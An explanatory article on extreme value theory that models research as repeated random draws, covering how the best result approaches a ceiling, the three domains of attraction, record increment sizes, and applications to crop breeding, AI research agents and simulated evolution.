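# Bounded improvement sizes: how the best of many research attempts approaches a ceiling

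## What does it mean for research results to have a ceiling?

Economists often model research as repeated sampling. Each attempt at a better crop variety, drug or algorithm gives a result of unpredictable quality, and people use the best result so far and discard the rest. In this model the state of the art is the maximum of a growing collection of random numbers, and how it improves depends on the probability distribution they are drawn from. If the distribution has a largest possible value, the best result can keep improving only by getting closer to that limit. If it has no largest value, enough attempts will exceed any given level. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, covers both cases.

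Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, set out an early version of the model after studying sugarcane breeding. A breeder tests a batch of seedlings, picks the best one, and replaces the variety in the fields only if the new one yields more. Otherwise the breeder keeps the current variety and continues searching.

### Ten teams and one program

Suppose ten teams independently try to speed up the same computer program. Each team's speed-up is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, where 100 percent means that the program runs twice as fast. We call each team's result a draw. The ceiling, which statisticians call the upper endpoint, is the lowest number that no draw can exceed, in this case 100 percent. The shortfall is the distance from the best draw to the ceiling, so if the best team reaches 88 percent, the shortfall is 12 percentage points.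 A draw that beats every earlier draw is a record.

The best of the ten results is below a given value only if all ten are. Each team has a 0.9 chance of a speed-up below 90 percent, so the chance that all ten fall below 90 percent is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The chance that at least one team exceeds 90 percent is therefore about 65 percent. In general, if F(x) is the chance that a single draw is at or below x, the chance that the best of n independent draws is at or below x is F(x)ⁿ. Most of extreme value theory builds on this expression. *The Three Extreme Value Distributions* (Hansen, 2020) uses it to derive that the best of n draws is, on average, above a share n/(n+1) of the distribution. For ten teams that share is 10/11, and because the speed-ups are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the average best is about 91 percent.

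The share is 10/11 for every continuous distribution, whether or not results are evenly spread or have a ceiling. Jones (2022) proves a closely related fact in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, that after K draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. This holds by symmetry, because before anyone sees a result, each of eleven teams is equally likely to have the best one. The eleventh team therefore has one chance in eleven of setting a record.

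Records therefore become rarer at the same pace with or without a ceiling, so a slowdown is not evidence of a limit. For example, according to Evenson and Kislev, at a sugarcane breeding station in Barbados between 1929 and 1939, the first five successful varieties of a new programme took about 1,800 seedlings each and the next nine about 2,700 each. An older programme at the same station, still using a population that breeders had been searching since 1880, needed 13,000 per success. Repeated draws from any fixed distribution would produce roughly this pattern, so it doesn't show whether cane yields had a ceiling.

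Even if improvement stopped completely, that would not settle whether results have a ceiling. In Evenson and Kislev's model, the breeder eventually gives up because the expected gain from one more trial falls below its cost. But they illustrate the model with the exponential distribution, which has no upper limit, so there are still better seedlings to find when the breeder stops.

### The three classes

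Distributions differ in how far the best draw moves as attempts pile up. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett found in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko proved in full in 1943, that the possibilities are surprisingly few. Take the best of n draws, subtract one number and divide by another, where both numbers may depend on n. If the result settles into a definite random pattern as n grows, that pattern belongs to one of three families. The theorem does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Fraga Alves and Neves, in *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain*, give the single formula that holds all three:

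$$\Pr\left(\frac{M_n-b_n}{a_n}\le x\right)\;\longrightarrow\;\exp\left\{-(1+\xi x)^{-1/\xi}\right\}, \qquad 1+\xi x>0$$

Here Mₙ is the best of n draws, aₙ > 0 and bₙ are rescaling constants, and ξ is the extreme value index. The sign of ξ determines the class, and when ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes exp(−e⁻ˣ).

Distributions with a negative ξ belong to the Weibull domain of attraction. They have a ceiling, and the chance of landing within a small distance s of it is proportional to s^α, where α is the tail index and ξ = −1/α. For the ten teams, α is 1, so a team is half as likely to come within 5 points of the ceiling as within 10. Qiu and Zhang (2026), in *On convergence of some normalized extreme order statistics*, also work through a distribution whose density is shaped like a half circle, which thins out towards its edge and has an α of 3/2. A larger α makes draws near the ceiling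 rarer, so the best draw's shortfall shrinks more slowly as attempts are added.

The Gumbel domain (ξ = 0) includes most of the familiar thin-tailed distributions, such as the exponential distribution and the normal distribution, which describes adult heights fairly well. In the Fréchet domain (ξ > 0), the tail falls off only as a power of x. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, and Jones lists city sizes, firm employment, incomes and wealth among the quantities that follow it.

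We can see how much the class matters by keeping a single team's average speed-up at 50 percent and changing only the shape of the distribution. The Pareto example has an exponent of 2, so doubling a target divides the chance of reaching it by four.

| Distribution of one draw | Class | ξ | Average best of 10 | Average best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 100 | Weibull | −1 | 91 | 99.9 |
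| Exponential | Gumbel | 0 | 146 | 374 |
| Pareto, minimum 25 | Fréchet | ½ | 142 | 1,401 |

With ten teams, the best result is nearly the same under the exponential and Pareto distributions, though slightly lower under the Pareto. The difference becomes large only with many more teams.

The theorem applies only if the rescaled maximum converges to a limiting distribution, and for some distributions it doesn't. Jones discusses one example, in which the logarithm of a draw follows a Pareto distribution. The draws have a tail too heavy for any subtraction and division to make the maximum converge.

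Every distribution in the Weibull domain has a ceiling, but so do some distributions outside it. Fraga Alves and Neves give several examples that belong to the Gumbel domain. In one of them, the chance of exceeding x is exp(−tan(x/β)) for x between 0 and βπ/2, where β is a positive constant. As x nears the upper end, the tangent goes to infinity, so the chance of a still better draw drops faster than any power of the remaining distance. Draws close to the ceiling are so rare that the rescaled maximum follows the same limiting law as a maximum of normal or exponential draws. An estimate of ξ near zero is therefore compatible with a ceiling.

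### Two things called Weibull

The bounded class, called the Weibull domain, is easily confused with the ordinary Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the strength of materials and which has no upper limit. In *Testing the Extreme Value Domain of Attraction*, a study of how much beneficial mutations help an organism, Beisel, Rokyta and colleagues (2007) point out that the ordinary Weibull distribution belongs to the Gumbel domain, not the Weibull domain. Jones shows that the best of K draws from this distribution grows slowly but without limit, in proportion to (log K) raised to the power 1/β, where β is now the distribution's shape parameter.

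The shared name comes from minima, which Hansen explains with a chain under load. The chain breaks at its weakest link, so its strength is the smallest of many link strengths, none of which can be below zero. The smallest of many draws above such a floor follows, after rescaling, the ordinary Weibull law. Reversing the sign of every number turns the floor into a ceiling and the minimum into a maximum, and the law becomes the reversed Weibull, which is the one in the theorem. *Weibull Maximum Extreme Value Distribution*, a manual entry for SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, defines this law only for numbers below zero, with zero as the ceiling.

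Qiu and Zhang prove that in bounded searches, the rescaled shortfall (the gap between the best draw and the ceiling) follows an ordinary Weibull distribution when α is at least 1. Like a link's strength, a shortfall can't go below zero. So the best draw can follow a reversed Weibull distribution, and its shortfall an ordinary one, even when the draws themselves are uniform.

### Level and step

"AI improvements have a ceiling" can mean that there is a limit on the level, which is how good the best technique is, or on the step, which is how much one improvement adds to that level. All ten teams in the example started from the same program and competed once, so their draws were levels, and the ceiling meant that the program would never run more than twice as fast as the original. A score on a fixed exam has the same kind of ceiling, since no method can score above 100%.

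Suppose the teams instead compete every year, each time starting from the previous winner's program, with speed-ups still spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent of its current speed. Each draw is now a step up from the current level. No single step can more than double the speed, but the level has no limit. The winning step multiplies the speed by about 1.91 on average, and ten years of such steps multiply it about 640-fold on average. A limit on step size therefore doesn't guarantee a limit on the level, although the total stays finite if the steps shrink fast enough, as gains of 50, 25, 12.5 points and so on never add up to more than 100. A ceiling on the level does always limit the steps, because no step can be larger than the current shortfall.

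A level can also pass its ceiling if the distribution changes, because a ceiling applies only to a particular distribution. In Evenson and Kislev's model, basic research shifts the distribution that applied researchers search. If basic research and testing both proceed at constant rates, practical technology eventually improves at the same rate as basic knowledge. In Barbados, for example, the older breeding programme released ten important varieties from 1902 to 1912 but only one from 1914 to 1928. In 1929 the station began crossing plants deliberately for desired traits, which gave it a new population to search. That population yielded 14 commercially important varieties in about a decade.

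In AI research, a draw can be either a level or a step, and it takes some care to tell which. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, released an agent called autoresearch that edits the training script of a small language model, typically trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit only if the model's error on held-out text goes down. VentureBeat reported that in two days the agent tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 improvements that also worked on larger models. Together they cut the training time on a standard benchmark from 2.02 hours to 1.80. If the 700 trials had been independent draws from one fixed distribution of levels, the expected number that beat every earlier trial would have been 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/700, or about seven. The agent found well over that number, probably because it kept each successful edit and built the next one on top of it, so its draws were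 steps. A limit on the value of a single edit would not by itself limit the total improvement from a long run of edits.

Whether results have a ceiling matters for AI because AI companies can quickly add searchers, either people or agents. If the level has a ceiling, the extra searchers find ever smaller advances. In the table, going from 10 draws to 1,000 raises the best uniform result by nine points. With a Pareto tail, the same expansion raises the best result tenfold, and records become rarer but larger. Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, analyse a related problem in which competitors pay for each draw and the best accepted draw wins a fixed prize. They mention AI laboratories tuning model architectures as similar in spirit, though their model leaves out that a laboratory's earnings also depend on how good its result is. When each competitor can make only a limited number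 of draws, heavy tails make it efficient to have more competitors. When draws are unlimited, two competitors are best whatever the distribution. With unlimited draws, each competitor accepts a result with a probability that depends only on the number of competitors, the cost of a draw and the size of the prize, so an outsider could not tell from how long they searched whether their results had a ceiling.

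## How fast does the best of many draws approach the ceiling?

In the ten-team example, where the tail index α is 1, going from 10 teams to 1,000 cuts the average shortfall from about 9 points to a tenth of a point. If α were 20, the same expansion would cut it only from 87 points to 69. The benefit of extra searching below a ceiling therefore depends mostly on α.

### The condition at the ceiling

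Let p(s) be the chance that a single draw lands within a distance s of the ceiling. The exact condition for the Weibull domain, which Gnedenko found in 1943, is a little looser than p(s) being proportional to s^α. Bingham and Ostaszewski (2020), in *Extremes and regular variation*, state it in terms of regular variation, which here means that rescaling the distance changes the probability by a fixed power:

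$$\lim_{s\to 0}\frac{p(cs)}{p(s)}=c^{\alpha}\qquad\text{for every } c>0$$

Close enough to the ceiling, halving the width of the top strip divides the chance of landing in it by 2^α. A distribution belongs to the Weibull domain if and only if it has a ceiling and meets this condition. The condition allows an extra factor that changes more slowly than any power. For example, α is still 2 if p(s) equals s² log(1/s) for small s.

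In 1936 Richard von Mises gave a condition that is easier to check. It uses the hazard rate, which is the density f(x) divided by the chance of landing above x. If the hazard rate times the remaining distance to the ceiling x* settles down to a positive number, the distribution is in the Weibull domain and that number is α:

$$\lim_{x\to x^*}\frac{(x^*-x)\,f(x)}{1-F(x)}=\alpha$$

For uniform draws between 0 and 1, the density is 1 and the chance of landing above x is 1 − x, so the expression equals 1 everywhere. For a density of 5(1 − x)⁴, the chance of landing above x is (1 − x)⁵, and the expression equals 5.

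The reciprocal of the hazard rate at x is roughly the amount by which a draw that beats x typically exceeds it. Under von Mises's condition, the distance to the ceiling is always about α times this amount, however close the search has come. A draw that beats the current best therefore typically covers a good part of the remaining distance when α is 1, but about a twentieth of it when α is 20.

Von Mises's condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a density can wiggle near the ceiling while the probabilities under it still follow a power law. *On the relation between extremal dependence and concomitants* (2023) reproduces a result from Resnick's 1987 textbook that the condition and the power law are equivalent if the density never rises on the way to the ceiling. Bingham and Ostaszewski note that every distribution in the domain has nearly the same probabilities near its ceiling as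 some distribution that satisfies von Mises's condition, so little is lost by assuming it.

### The chance that every draw misses

The limit law follows in a few lines from the chance that all the draws miss the top strip. Take a distribution whose range has length 1 and for which p(s) is exactly s^α, and let Dₙ be the shortfall after n draws. The shortfall exceeds s only if every draw misses the top strip of width s. One draw misses it with probability 1 − s^α, so

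$$\Pr(D_n>s)=(1-s^{\alpha})^n$$

For any fixed strip, this probability goes to zero as n grows, because sooner or later some draw lands in the strip. To get a lasting pattern we have to narrow the strip as the draws accumulate. The natural width is n^(−1/α), since a draw lands in a strip of that width with probability 1/n, and n draws put one result there on average. If we measure the shortfall in multiples x of this width, the expression becomes

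$$\Pr\left(D_n>x\,n^{-1/\alpha}\right)=\left(1-\frac{x^{\alpha}}{n}\right)^{n}\;\longrightarrow\;e^{-x^{\alpha}}$$

The last step is the usual limit for compound interest, and the right-hand side is the ordinary Weibull law. The approximation is already good with 100 uniform draws. The chance that all of them miss the top 1 percent of the range is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6 percent, and the limit e⁻¹ is 36.8 percent.

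The same steps work for any distribution in the domain. We choose the width wₙ so that p(wₙ) = 1/n. Regular variation then makes p(xwₙ) close to x^α/n, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

### The expected shortfall

The average of a quantity that can't be negative equals the area under the curve of its exceedance probabilities. Integrating (1 − s^α)ⁿ from 0 to 1 gives

$$E[D_n]=\Gamma\!\left(1+\tfrac1\alpha\right)\frac{\Gamma(n+1)}{\Gamma\!\left(n+1+\tfrac1\alpha\right)}\;\approx\;\Gamma\!\left(1+\tfrac1\alpha\right)n^{-1/\alpha}$$

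where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, so that Γ(n+1) = n!. The middle expression is exact for every n in this model. For α = 1 it reduces to 1/(n+1), which is the 1/11 of the ten teams. When α is 1 or more, the factor Γ(1+1/α) stays between 0.88 and 1, so almost everything depends on the power of n.

| α | Average shortfall, 1 draw | 100 draws | 10,000 draws | Increase in draws that halves the shortfall |
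|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.019% | 0.000002% | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 50% | 0.99% | 0.01% | 2 times |
| 5 | 83% | 36.5% | 14.6% | 32 times |
| 20 | 95% | 77.3% | 61.4% | 1,048,576 times |

The shortfalls are percentages of the full range. The last column is 2^α, because multiplying n by 2^α halves n^(−1/α). This factor is the same for every halving, so if the total number of draws doubles every year, the shortfall halves every α years.

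With an α of 20, a search that has made 10,000 draws needs about 10 billion to halve its shortfall. Reducing the average shortfall to 1 percent takes 99 draws when α is 1, about 6.5 billion when α is 5 and about 6 × 10³⁹ when α is 20. These values of α are plausible because, in a random search over smoothly varying settings, α is half the number of independent settings, so 10 settings give an α of 5 and 40 give an α of 20.

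For most distributions, p(s) is not exactly s^α at every s. If p(s) is close to ks^α near the ceiling, for some constant k, the approximate formula still holds with kn in place of n. Doubling each attempt's chance of landing near the ceiling therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of attempts. Either change lowers the average shortfall by about 13 percent when α is 5 and by about 3 percent when α is 20. A research team with a large α would gain far more from lowering α, for instance by finding that most of its settings don't matter.

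The limit law alone doesn't guarantee that the average shortfall follows this formula, since rare but very large shortfalls could raise the average. Qiu and Zhang rule this out for α of at least 1 by showing that the chance of a large rescaled shortfall falls exponentially. They also simulated three bounded distributions 5,000 times each. With only 20 draws, the average rescaled shortfall was within 1 percent of its limit for α = 1.5 and α = 2.5, and within 8 percent for α = 1.

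The variance formula also shows how much luck matters. When α is 1, the standard deviation of the shortfall is about as large as its average, so two equally large research efforts can easily end at very different distances from the ceiling. The standard deviation falls to about 23 percent of the average when α is 5 and 6 percent when α is 20, so progress is slow but predictable when α is large.

When α is below 1, draws cluster near the ceiling. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2025) analyse such a case as a simplified model of sampling many answers from a language model. A statistical model produces k random answers to a numerical question, and a judge with access to the right answer picks the closest one. The error is the squared distance from the right answer, and the ceiling is an error of zero. The chance that an answer lands within a small distance d of the right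 answer is proportional to d, so the chance of a squared error below s is proportional to √s. α is therefore 1/2, and the average error of the chosen answer falls as 1/k². If the answers centre on the right answer, the average squared error of the best of 100 is about 0.03 percent of that of a single answer.

The error falls more slowly if the model rarely gives answers close to the right one. When the density of answers near the truth is proportional to d^β, Halder and Pehlevan find that the error falls as k^(−2/(1+β)), so α is (1+β)/2. They also sampled answers to grade-school mathematics problems from several language models. When a strong checker picked the answer, the share of wrong answers fell roughly as a power of k, but the exponent was not 2.

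With a weak judge, the same experiments produced a different curve. Error was lowest at some finite number of samples and rose with further sampling. The derivation above assumes that people can recognise the best draw. If they select on a flawed measure instead, more draws also give them more chances to pick a result that only looks good, and the true shortfall may stop shrinking.

### Why a large α looks like no ceiling at all

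For α = 20, the chance that a draw lands more than y above the bottom of a range of length 1 is (1 − y)²⁰. For small y, this is almost the same as e^(−20y), the chance under an exponential distribution, which has no ceiling. The average draw reaches only about 5 percent of the range, where the two curves nearly coincide. The table compares the average best result under a ceiling of 100 with the average best result under an exponential distribution with the same average draw.

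| Draws | Ceiling at 100, α = 20 | Exponential, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 13.9 |
| 100 | 22.7 | 24.7 |
| 10,000 | 38.6 | 46.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 51.2 | 68.5 |

After 100 draws, the average best results of the two distributions differ by two points, while the best result of any one search varies by about five points in either direction by chance. The exponential distribution's average best result doesn't pass 100 until about 740 million draws. Someone who saw only the best of a few hundred results could hardly tell which distribution they came from.

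With natural logarithms, n^(−1/α) equals e^(−(log n)/α), which is close to 1 − (log n)/α while log n is small compared with α. In that phase, each tenfold increase in draws adds a nearly constant amount to the best result, as it does under an exponential distribution. The gains shrink noticeably only once log n is comparable to α, which happens when n is near e^α. That is about 150 draws for α = 5 and about 485 million for α = 20.

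Conversely, draws with no ceiling can produce maxima that look bounded. The normal distribution is the classic case. Its extreme value index ξ is zero, but its maxima approach the Gumbel law very slowly. Fisher and Tippett noticed in 1928 that for any realistic number of normal draws, a bounded law of the Weibull type fits the maximum better than the Gumbel law. *Penultimate analysis of the conditional multivariate extremes tail model* (Lugrin, Davison and Tawn, 2019) gives the best-fitting index after n draws as approximately −1/(2 log n). With this index, the approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/(log n)², instead of 1/log n with the Gumbel law.

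If we calculate this index exactly for the normal distribution, 100 draws behave as if α were about 8, and 10,000 draws as if it were about 17. The fitted law also has a ceiling, about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean for 100 draws and 7.9 for 10,000. This ceiling is roughly twice as far from the mean as the typical best draw, and it rises as the search continues. A bounded curve that fits the best results so far is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling, since the apparent ceiling may rise with more draws.

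### Ceilings outside the Weibull domain

No finite α describes the bounded distributions in the Gumbel domain, because they thin out near the ceiling faster than any power. Johnson (2020), in *Information-theoretic convergence of extreme values to the Gumbel distribution*, uses an example that Gnedenko gave in 1943, in which draws lie between 0 and 1 and

$$F(x)=1-\exp\left(-\frac{x}{1-x}\right)$$

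In terms of the distance s = 1 − x, the chance of landing within s of the ceiling is e^(1−1/s). Within a tenth of the ceiling this is about 1 in 8,100, and within a twentieth it is about 1 in 180 million. To find the typical shortfall after n draws, we again look for the strip that catches one draw on average. Setting e^(1−1/s) equal to 1/n and solving for s gives

$$s_n=\frac{1}{1+\log n}$$

The typical shortfall is about 17.8 percent after 100 draws, 9.8 percent after 10,000 and 5.1 percent after 100 million. Halving the shortfall left after n draws takes a total of about 2.7n² draws. After 100 draws, that total is about 27,000, or 272 times as many, and after 10,000 draws it is about 270 million, or 27,000 times as many. In the Weibull domain each halving multiplies the number of draws by the same factor, but here the factor grows without limit, as if α kept rising during the search.

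The reciprocal of the hazard rate explains why the best draw from this distribution follows the Gumbel law in the limit. In Gnedenko's example the reciprocal is s², so at a typical shortfall of sₙ the distance to the ceiling is 1/sₙ, or 1 + log n, times this reciprocal. As n grows, the best draw gets closer to the ceiling, but its typical random variation shrinks faster. The ceiling therefore gets farther away relative to that variation, and it does not affect the shape of the limiting law.

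The approach can be slower or faster than in this example and still be logarithmic. Fraga Alves and Neves describe a family in which a draw lands within s of the ceiling with probability exp(−s^(−β)), so the level that one draw in n exceeds is (log n)^(−1/β) below the ceiling. Halving this distance means increasing the number of draws from n to n² if β is 1, and to n⁴ if β is 2. In the second case, a search that has made 100 draws needs 100 million in total.

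A logarithmic approach to the ceiling can leave a smaller shortfall than a power law in any search that people could actually carry out. After 10,000 draws, the typical shortfall is about 10 percent in Gnedenko's example, compared with 61 percent for the power law with an α of 20. The power law gets closer to the ceiling only after roughly 10³⁹ draws. The class of a distribution determines how the shortfall shrinks in the long run, but the constants can matter more for a practical number of draws.

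Other bounded distributions, such as some that approach their ceiling in steps, belong to none of the three classes. Suppose a method's remaining error halves with each success in a run of coin tosses that ends at the first failure. The length of the run follows a geometric distribution. Tiago de Oliveira (2017), in *Attraction Structure and Speed of Convergence*, shows that the geometric distribution is in neither the Gumbel nor the Fréchet domain, because its jumps never become small relative to the remaining tail probability. The chance that the error is within s of zero also changes in jumps as s shrinks, so the ratio in Gnedenko's condition does not converge. The shortfall still shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, as it does for uniform draws, but with an oscillation that persists however large n becomes.

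A single draw can also have a positive probability of landing exactly on the ceiling, as when a program passes every test in a fixed suite. If that probability is p, at least one of n draws hits the ceiling with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the first hit takes 1/p draws on average. With a p of 1 percent, the chance of having reached the ceiling is 63 percent after 100 draws and 99.3 percent after 500. Once a draw hits the ceiling, the shortfall stays at zero. Rescaling the maximum cannot give a nontrivial limiting distribution, because after enough draws the maximum almost certainly equals the ceiling.

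A distribution can combine a lump at the ceiling with a power law below it. Suppose that a draw hits the ceiling with probability p and otherwise has the shortfall distribution of the earlier model. The chance that all n draws fall short by more than s is then (1 − p)ⁿ(1 − s^α)ⁿ, so the expected shortfall is the earlier formula times (1 − p)ⁿ. With an α of 5 and a p of 0.1 percent, the lump lowers the average shortfall after 100 draws only from 36.5 percent to 33 percent. After 10,000 draws, it lowers the average from 14.6 percent to less than a thousandth of a percent.

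Every search over a finite list has such a lump, since at least one item is the best. Ten settings with ten options each give 10 billion combinations. If one combination is best and a search picks at random, p is one in 10 billion. Over a few thousand draws, the lump is too small to notice, and a smooth distribution with a suitable α can describe the search well. The search needs about 10 billion draws to have a 63 percent chance of finding the best combination.

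## How large is each new record below a ceiling?

To calculate the shortfall after n draws, we need to know n, which outsiders usually don't because people rarely publish failed attempts. People do publish records, such as the successive best scores on an AI benchmark. We can learn about the tail from how much each record beats the last, though not from when records occur, because the size of the improvement depends on how probability is distributed above the old record.

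### The record rule

Suppose the best draw so far is a distance g below the ceiling, and the chance of landing within s of the ceiling is proportional to s^α for every s up to g. The next record is the next draw that lands within g. Among all draws that do so, a share (s/g)^α land within the smaller distance s. A uniform random number U between 0 and 1 gives the same distribution if we raise it to the power 1/α and multiply by g, so the new shortfall is

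$$g_{\text{new}}=g\,U^{1/\alpha},\qquad E[g_{\text{new}}]=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}\,g$$

On average, a record closes 1/(α+1) of the remaining gap, which is half when α is 1, a fifth when α is 4 and a tenth when α is 9. This average does not depend on the number of failed draws before the record or on the constant in front of s^α. A team that doubles its chance of landing near the ceiling therefore gets records sooner, but they are no larger.

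With an α of 4 and a gap of 100 points, the first record gains 20 points on average, the second 16, the third 12.8 and the tenth 2.7. After ten records, an average of (4/5)¹⁰ of the gap remains, or about 11 points. Individual searches vary a lot. Half have less than 9 points left after ten records, and the middle 80 percent have between 3 and 21. After many records below a ceiling of this type, the logarithm of the remaining gap is approximately normal, a 1973 result by Sidney Resnick that Wergen (2012) reviews in *Records in stochastic processes*.

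Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr (2017), in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series*, give the average number of records in n independent draws as about ln n + 0.577, counting the first draw as a record. The average reaches ten after about 12,400 draws, and a search of that length typically has between seven and thirteen records. This count connects the record rule to the earlier formula for the shortfall, because each record typically multiplies the shortfall by e^(−1/α), and roughly ln n such factors multiply to n^(−1/α).

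### Shrinking, level and growing steps

Under an exponential distribution, the average step stays the same size as the record rises. The part of the distribution above any point has the same shape as the whole, so the amount by which a new record beats the old one always follows the same exponential distribution.

Under a Pareto distribution, steps grow in proportion to the current record. If the exponent is a, the next record equals the current record divided by U^(1/a), where U is uniform between 0 and 1, and the average step is the current record divided by a − 1. With an exponent of 2, each new record is on average twice the previous one. If the exponent is 1 or less, the average step is infinite.

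For all three tails, each average step is 1/(1−ξ) times the one before, where ξ is the extreme value index and must be below 1. The table shows three searches, each starting from a point where the next record adds 1 unit on average.

| Tail | ξ | 1st step | 2nd | 5th | 10th | Total of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 5 units away, α = 4 | −¼ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 4.5 |
| Exponential | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
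| Pareto, exponent 2 | ½ | 1 | 2 | 16 | 512 | 1,023 |

A few enormous records dominate the Pareto averages, and half of all such searches gain less than about 125 units in ten records.

Independent draws under a fixed ceiling thus give steps that shrink geometrically with the record's number, but only on average. About 31 percent of steps are larger than the step before if α is 1, and about 44 percent if α is 4. Miller and Ben-Naim (2013), in *Scaling Exponent for Incremental Records*, studied how often every step in a series is smaller than the one before. For uniform draws, where α is 1, the chance of this is 3/4 after two draws. In long series it falls in proportion to N^(−0.318), where N is the number of draws, so it halves with each ninefold increase in N. They also checked the result on about 189,000 earthquakes, counting each new shortest wait between two quakes as a record, with the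 floor at zero taking the place of the ceiling. The measured exponent was 0.30 ± 0.03.

A single history is therefore a poor guide to the tail, and waiting for more records helps little because twenty records take about 270 million draws. With an α of 20, the average step halves only after about 14 records, which take over 800,000 draws, so the steps look about the same size for most of any realistic search.

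Pooling many short histories works better. In standard economic models of job search, an employed worker moves only for a higher wage, so each move sets a personal record. Barlevy (2008), in *Identification of Search Models using Record Statistics*, applied record theory to wages from the US National Longitudinal Survey of Youth. The data ruled out wage-offer distributions with extreme negative skewness, meaning a long tail of low offers.

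Under the bounded distributions in the Gumbel domain, steps shrink more slowly than geometrically. In Gnedenko's example, the typical shortfall after k records is about 1/(k+1) of the range. On average, about 10 percent of the range remains after ten records and about 5 percent after twenty, whereas a power law with an α of 4 leaves about 1 percent after twenty. Each record closes a smaller share of the remaining gap than the last, and the ratio of each step to the one before rises towards 1.

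### Simulated evolution

Biologists have proposed using these patterns to find out whether beneficial mutations have a maximum effect. In their models, a draw is a mutation and its value is the mutant's fitness, which measures how well it reproduces. A better mutant can still die out by chance while it is rare. *Adaptive walks and distribution of beneficial fitness effects* (Seetharaman and Jain, 2013) accounts for this. For small advantages, a mutant's chance of taking over the population is proportional to its advantage, so the mutants that succeed tend to be the better ones. Below a ceiling, the steps still shrink geometrically, but each success closes 2/(α+2) of the gap on average, instead of 1/(α+1). For an α of 4, that is a third instead of a fifth.

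That calculation assumes mutations are rare enough that each spreads before the next appears. John and Seetharaman (2016), in *Exploiting the Adaptation Dynamics to Predict the Distribution of Beneficial Fitness Effects*, tested whether the pattern holds when many mutants compete. They ran 100,000 simulations for each setting, each with 10,000 asexual organisms over 10,000 generations. Each mutant's fitness was drawn independently of its parent's from a distribution that was uniform between 0 and 1, exponential with a mean of 1, or a power law with ξ = 1/4. Mutants appeared at an average rate of either one per hundred generations or 50 per generation. They counted a step when a new type came to account for more than half of the population's reproduction.

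They varied the starting fitness f₀ and measured the gain at the first step. When mutations were rare and f₀ was high, the simulations matched the calculated values:

| Fitness distribution | Average gain at the first step | As starting fitness rises |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ceiling at 1 | 0.66 − 0.67f₀ | Gain falls |
| Exponential | 2.0 | Gain stays level |
| Power law, ξ = ¼ | 1.89 + 0.6f₀ | Gain grows |

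Under the uniform distribution, where α is 1, a step closes 2/(α+2), or two-thirds, of the remaining gap. With 50 mutants per generation, the first step closed about 99 percent of the gap, because the best of many competitors took over. As the starting fitness rose, the gain still fell under the bounded distribution, approached a constant under the exponential, and grew under the power law. Each later step starts from a higher fitness, so the same trends should appear from one step to the next, and Seetharaman and Jain found them in simulations of successive steps.

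The test requires measuring gains in absolute units, because gains as a percentage of starting fitness fell under all three distributions. For example, a constant gain of 2 is 50 percent of a fitness of 4 but 10 percent of a fitness of 20. The population must also start with fairly high fitness. Under the exponential distribution, gains from a low start rose towards the constant when mutations were rare and fell towards it when mutations were common, so a narrow range of low starting values could suggest the wrong tail. Seetharaman and Jain add that the population must still be far from a local peak, where no single mutation increases fitness. Near such a peak, gains can fall whatever the tail.

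John and Seetharaman also measured how fast average fitness rose. The gain per generation fell roughly as a power of time under all three distributions. When mutations were rare, the exponents were 1.86 (uniform), about 1 (exponential) and 0.66 (power law); when mutations were common, they were 2.02, 1 and 0.76. If every draw counted immediately and the best always won, the exponent would be 1 − ξ, which gives 2, 1 and 0.75. How quickly the gains shrink therefore depends on the distribution's tail. As of 2016, no experiment had measured both the gains and the underlying distribution of mutations in the same population.

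### When the pattern fails

In these simulations, a mutant's fitness did not depend on its parent's. If each attempt builds on the current best, the steps can reflect how people or organisms search rather than whether there is a ceiling. Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr (2016), in *Exact statistics of record increments of random walks and Lévy flights*, analysed series in which each value is the previous one plus a random jump, equally likely to go up or down. The size of a record step then has the same distribution for every record, even if no jump can exceed a fixed size. A series with bounded jumps can therefore show the level steps of an exponential tail. If the jumps are percentages of the current level, as in the yearly speed-up contest, the steps grow with the level and resemble those of a Pareto tail.

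A local search can also hide a ceiling on the level. Suppose each attempt can add at most 1 point to the current best, and the ceiling is 100 points away. The steps won't start to shrink until the gap is about 1 point.

Dependence doesn't always have this effect. Seetharaman and Jain also simulated genomes made of two independent halves. Each mutation changed only one half, so the mutant kept part of its parent's fitness. Successive gains still shrank when fitness had a ceiling and grew when it followed a power law. The record rule requires the new shortfall, as a fraction of the old one, to have the same distribution at every record. Some searches that start from the current best come close to meeting this condition.

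In *The distribution of fitness effects during adaptive walks*, O'Brien, Holland and colleagues (2024) simulated 5,000 organisms adapting to a new best value of a trait, with each mutation adding a random amount to the current genetic value. In the version where genetic effects add up, ξ for the beneficial mutations was about −2 and fairly stable, so α was about 1/2. We'd expect this if fitness falls with the square of the distance from the best value and mutations land evenly around it, as with the squared errors that Halder and Pehlevan studied. In another version, a small network of interacting genes produced the trait, and ξ tended to fall as the population adapted. A falling ξ means a falling α, so the share of the gap that a record closes would not stay constant. Successful mutations became smaller in both versions, but populations that came close to the best value needed only 1.4 steps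 on average, too few to show whether the decline was geometric.

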